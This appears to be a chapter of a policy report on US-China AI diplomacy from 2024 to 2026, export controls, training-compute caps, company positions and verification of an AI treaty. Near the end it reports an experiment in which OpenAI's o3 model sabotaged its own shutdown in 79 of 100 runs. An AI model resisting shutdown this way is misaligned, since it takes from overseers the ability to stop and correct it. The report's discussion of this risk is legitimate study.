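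## Would Washington, Beijing and the companies accept it?

The United States and China have held government talks on AI since 2024, but neither has agreed to limit its AI development or to let the other inspect anything. They have promised to talk, to warn each other of AI incidents and, by an American account, to keep people involved in military decisions. Either country would give up very little by keeping these promises, compared with accepting a cap on training.

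### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first US-China government talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. They produced no joint statement or project, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. American officials complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials objected to American export controls on AI chips. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which concentrated on safety and misuse. Diplomats responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation, which suggests that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the wider relationship.

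That August, China's account of a meeting between the two countries' top security officials mentioned a second round of the intergovernmental dialogue, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reported. The second round never took place. The second Trump administration did not put it on the agenda, and the dialogue stalled, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Biden and Xi Jinping made the most specific commitment of 2024 in Lima that November, when they affirmed that people must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

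Trump and Xi restarted the process in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, but Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had discussed the plan in television interviews.

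In September, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Their texts are almost identical, but the American one, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)" where the Chinese one refers to AI. Trump prefers this term for AI in general, not just the smarter-than-human systems that the draft treaty would ban. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though the Chinese text does not use it.

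Neither government has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each owes the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). IAPS recommends learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. IAPS believes such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. At the September summit, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

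The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes a general call by Xi to keep AI under human control but does not mention the understanding Bessent described. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), nine days after the meeting neither side had explained how it would work.

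| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing beyond an exchange of views | Both governments, separately |
| Lima, November 2024 | People keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | The White House |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To start a government dialogue on AI | China's foreign ministry |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in separate texts |
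| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, in an interview |

None of these agreements came with an announced way to check compliance. The incident channel can work without one, but the military understanding needs one, because a country might gain an advantage in a war by letting AI act faster than its officers could. Outsiders can't see whether an officer approved a strike or a program launched it, and according to the Oxford study of verification, rules on AI-enabled weapons are barely verifiable today.

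As of early December, Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in the middle of the month. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, so tariffs will take some of their attention away from AI.

### What Washington will discuss

Bessent, who leads the American side, has kept the talks narrow. In September he presented the incident alerts as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). In May he had said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. A deal limited to that aim would restrict neither government.

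In a speech on 10 November, Bessent went slightly further and said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods isn't verification, because neither side would learn whether the other had run the tests or acted on the results. But the two governments would have to agree on what counts as a good test before they could verify a testing rule.

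Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said in September that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. A new Board of Trade handles tariffs, but it covers only "non-sensitive goods" and excludes AI, advanced chips and export controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. The two governments therefore have no announced forum in which Washington could offer chips in return for limits on AI.

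Some American experts favour this separation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the dialogue begin as a regular exchange of research and plans, without trading concessions. Red lines and restrictions on releasing models might follow once the two sides had built some trust, and any talks on export controls would be separate. This approach is sensible for exchanging information, since the exchange could collapse if either side tied it to a chip dispute. It would not work for a cap on training, because a country that gives up something valuable will want something in return.

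Trump has been reluctant to accept limits, though his statements vary. In May he told Fox News that "we want to have some guardrails", but that they are hard to add while the two countries are competing. On 24 September he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At the White House that same day, Xi called for safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

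After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". He also said he would not allow strong regulations that suppress the technology, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). These statements are consistent if "guardrails" means measures that do not slow American companies. A training cap would deliberately slow them, so Trump would have to change his position to accept one.

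Even a willing US president would have trouble organising inspections. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices with some role in governing frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or diplomacy with China. An executive order of June 2026 began building a classified process for evaluating the cyber abilities of models, but companies take part voluntarily. China's overlapping ministries create a similar problem.

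Congress has mostly worked on tighter chip controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced the MATCH Act, which would press allies to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. The pending annual defence bill also contains new chip restrictions. If Congress wrote more of these controls into law, a president could offer Beijing less without congressional consent.

A few members of Congress want to restrict American AI as well. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (*Reason*, 2026), but it has not become law. A formal treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Trump could sign a political agreement without a Senate vote, but he would probably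 still need a law to force American companies to admit Chinese inspectors.

### What Beijing asks for

Chinese leaders have publicly supported AI safety more consistently than Trump has, but in general terms. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Chinese officials also want the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI. In these statements, neither Xi nor the officials specified which systems China would limit or whether it would admit foreign inspectors.

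China has also proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang put forward in Shanghai in July 2025 together with an action plan for governing AI. Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose any AI arms control with China, describe the organization's themes as international cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks. They see it as a rival to the British and American institutes that test AI models, and as a way for Beijing to write the rules. A body built around those themes would not serve as an inspectorate, but it might help bring other countries into a regime that Washington and Beijing had already designed.

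Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that neither country benefits if AI makes it easier for small groups to launch cyberattacks or misuse biology (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*). She also warns that a government may mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. She proposes that the two countries discuss safety testing together and communicate better about major incidents. Both proposals now appear in the official plans.

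In the same collection, Sun Chenghao is more cautious about military matters. Nuclear weapons are so sensitive that neither side will reveal much soon, and he lists verification and lack of trust among the obstacles. Before attempting substantive military talks, he would strengthen the existing principle of human control, for instance by asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt it. These ideas draw on the 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security that Tsinghua and Brookings have held since 2019.

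Dong, also at Tsinghua, is the most favourable to verification. He wants scientists from both countries to design the checks together, using cryptography and records that reveal tampering so that companies do not have to expose their model weights. But he objects to how Washington uses the language of safety. He says that American institutions write most of the standards for American products, and that terms such as "frontier threshold" protect selected companies and give export controls "a respectable name". A compute threshold drafted in Washington would meet the same suspicion.

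Researchers at Fudan University call chips the most consequential and "readily verifiable" test of sincerity in the AI talks, almost the opposite of Brookings' advice to keep export controls separate. The Fudan researchers write that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" of chip sales as a substitute for fair market access. Under the terms reported in May, about ten Chinese companies could each buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The total of up to about 750,000 chips would equal more than a third of China's estimated AI compute. But the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, and the US government would take a share of the revenue. The Fudan researchers say the testing rule made China more worried about tampering and hidden back doors.

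Beijing may also be becoming more willing to limit the spread of models for its own reasons. In July, Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on overseas access to the most capable Chinese models, according to Quartz (2026), while Washington was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. If both governments adopted these measures, a joint rule on publishing the weights of dangerous models would require less change from either than it would now.

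### Would a limit freeze America's lead?

Dong's complaint is about standards and market access, but critics could make the related complaint that a compute limit would lock in an American lead. Whether it would depends on what the agreement limits.

A freeze on each country's total number of chips would lock in the US lead most directly. The United States has roughly 12 million H100-equivalents, six times China's total of about 2 million. Beijing would lose little at first, because Huawei's output this year is under 4% of Nvidia's, but it would lose much more later if Chinese factories expanded as planned. An equal ceiling at China's present level would remove that lead by requiring the United States to switch off about 10 million chips, which Washington would almost certainly refuse to do.

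A cap on the size of each training run looks fairer, because both countries would have the same limit. China has enough chips for many runs of 10^26 FLOP, so an American company's larger stock of chips would no longer let it train a bigger model. But if both countries kept their existing models, American companies would go on using models trained with more computing than the cap allows, and a Chinese company could not lawfully train one that large.

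Better methods would eventually let a smaller run match those models. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, a run at a cap C matches an older run of size R after

log(R / C) / log g years.

The table uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP for R, roughly the largest runs of 2025.

| g | Years to match at a cap of 10^26 FLOP | Years to match at a cap of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
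| 2 | 2.3 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 2.7 |

With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the head start would last a year or two on most estimates of g. With the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP, it could last most of a decade, and the treaty's bans on research into better methods would prolong it. Distillation could shorten the head start if American companies let Chinese developers collect enough answers from their models.

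The lead would be small, though. In December, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public American one, and China would keep its existing models too. Under a low cap, Beijing would accept a small disadvantage for a long time. That may be better than its prospects in an open race, in which the United States has several times as much computing power. The deal would be bad for China if the American companies' unreleased models were much stronger than their public ones, and Chinese negotiators would have no way to know. They could reasonably ask for the agreement to cover those models too.

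### What the companies want

Many people at leading American AI companies want governments to be able to slow AI development. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees in July 2026, asked for an international effort to build the tools for this, but not for an immediate halt. It therefore shows more support for verification research than for any particular cap.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes a law requiring frontier companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. Governments could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

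OpenAI head Sam Altman, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the September call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The charge is plausible for testing and paperwork, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. It is less convincing for a mandatory wait, which would first affect the companies with the strongest models.

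A single wait of 60 to 90 days could also use up most of the three-month public American lead, unless Chinese developers slowed down too. That gives American companies a commercial reason, apart from safety, to want China included.

Anthropic's stance on China makes its proposals for restraint harder for Beijing to trust. In May, while Trump was meeting Xi, the company published a report warning that Chinese laboratories were using distillation, rented computing and loopholes in export controls to catch up. The Fudan researchers describe the report as a call for measures to slow China's AI development, and a Chinese official could easily read the company's proposals for restraint as part of the same effort. A company can consistently support both slowing China and joint restraint, because it may want to slow a rival until the two countries can agree to slow down together.

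Nvidia's interests are different because it earns money from every additional chip. China's share of its revenue has fallen from more than 20% to around 5%, according to figures that the Fudan researchers cite. An agreement that reopened Chinese sales would help Nvidia, while a ceiling on each country's chips would hurt it. Nvidia may also have less influence in Washington than it had in the spring. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. China's foreign ministry has called the spying accusations groundless.

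Chinese developers have made some voluntary safety promises, but these did not involve inspectors or limits on compute. Zhipu was among the first 16 companies to sign safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a level they had set in advance. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a similar set of domestic commitments.

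A cap on large training runs would affect Chinese companies unevenly. Those short of advanced chips might lose less than their American rivals, and they would gain a great deal if the deal also gave them access to more chips. Huawei might then lose business, because its customers buy its chips partly for lack of better ones. Companies that publish their models' weights would also face awkward rules on release. Beijing has more power than Washington to make its companies comply, so Chinese companies' consent probably matters less than American companies' consent.

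American companies also risk breaking antitrust law if they agree with competitors to delay their products without a government order, even if their motive is safety. Subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on these grounds in September, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

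This is another practical reason for governments to impose the limits by law. A company is much safer obeying a statute than making a pact with its rivals. Bremmer and Suleyman's idea of having companies sign alongside the two governments would therefore need to be drafted carefully, so that each company accepted duties to its government and not to its competitors.

### Would China cheat and gain?

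Dodge and Hochberg expect Beijing to sign an AI agreement and cheat. They think China is behind in both models and hardware, so it would gain by secretly speeding up while everybody else slowed down. In their view, even an agreement with equal limits for both countries would in practice restrain only the United States.

They also fear that an AI body would spread American technology to China, and they cite a precedent from the 1950s. Under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, the United States shared civilian nuclear technology under international supervision, and some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. This is a good objection to the technology-sharing side of the World AI Cooperation Organization, but it has much less force against a regime in which inspectors count chips and only a verdict leaves a sealed room.

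China's weaker position also gives it a reason to keep an agreement. If China is behind and expects to fall further behind, it benefits a lot from a limit that both sides obey, and it would lose that benefit if the United States caught it cheating and withdrew. The United States would then resume the race with about 12 million H100-equivalents. The high end of the AI Futures Project's estimate of what China could hide is 240,000, or 2% of that. Cheating would benefit China only if the secret project gained a decisive advantage before anyone found it.

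Dodge and Hochberg would answer that AI might provide such an advantage, and this is their strongest argument. Coe and Vaynman's model shows why such an advantage matters. In the earlier example with invented numbers, when the prize was worth 100 to the cheat, the deal could hold only if the watcher caught about eight in nine failed attempts.

Shared risk changes that calculation. Suppose Chinese leaders believed that a secret, hurried project had a 30% chance of ending in a disaster that cost China 100. The expected value of success would fall to

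0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40.

With the other numbers unchanged, the watcher would have to catch only two in nine failed attempts. A monitoring system far too weak for governments that see AI only as a prize could be good enough for governments that also fear it. But the fear has to be real, and a government that wanted the other side to relax its checks would have a strong reason to fake it.

There is little public evidence of what leaders believe. Xi talks about human control, but Chinese researchers tend to emphasise misuse and accidents as well as loss of control. Trump describes AI as "mostly a great thing". Dodge and Hochberg don't think a treaty can control the spread of the most advanced AI, but they conclude that finding a way to do so is extremely important, and they accept part of the case that the danger is shared. They cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its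 own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had told it to allow shutdown.

Skeptics are more nearly right about what verification can do now than about what it could do later. They object that harmful work looks just like harmless work to an inspector, a problem that recomputation and network taps are meant to solve. Relying on a verification system to enforce a strict cap would be reckless until a complete system has passed a public test against a determined opponent, which is a reason to run such tests.

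Beijing has its own reasons to doubt Washington. The Geneva dialogue stalled after a change of president, and the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A Chinese negotiator might expect the United States to collect inspection data for a few years and then leave the agreement. Inspection alone cannot remove that fear, because it cannot show what a country's next government will do.

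### What each side might trade

Washington would probably want an honest count of China's chips, including smuggled ones, and access to its largest data centres. Before the September talks, American officials planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, according to a *Nikkei* report that Stanciuc cites. They also want steadier supplies of Chinese rare earths. Beijing would probably want advanced chips and chipmaking machines on fairer terms, a role in writing the tests, and proof that American equipment contained no back doors.

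Chips are the obvious thing for Washington to offer Beijing in return for limits on AI, but the two governments are far from agreement. Beijing has shown little interest in the H200, which Bessent said in November was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said in May that it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and move ahead.

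Chips are also hard to take back. Suppose the United States shipped 250,000 H200s a quarter in return for compliance and discovered a violation after six months. China would keep 500,000 chips, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about six days. Smaller shipments would reduce the loss but not eliminate it.

Rented computing would be a safer reward because the owner can withdraw it at once. The two governments could give Chinese companies access to advanced chips in a third country, with joint monitoring and a limit on the size of each job. The Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres takes the opposite approach. Beijing might dislike the arrangement too, since it wants to depend less on foreign computing and this would let Washington threaten to switch off the chips.

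Selling chips openly could help with verification. Inspectors could register each chip before delivery, making these among the best-documented chips in China, and Chinese companies would have less reason to buy from smugglers. But Beijing already objects to American officials testing chips in transit. A joint inspection in a neutral country, where Chinese engineers could take sample chips apart, would answer part of that objection.

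A first exchange could leave chips off the agenda and American export controls in force. Bessent expects the two countries to compare methods for testing models, and Dong wants their scientists to design verification together. A joint trial on small clusters, like the nuclear experiment of 1988, would be a natural start. China would still have to decide whether to take part without any easing of the chip controls, a step its researchers treat as the test of American sincerity.
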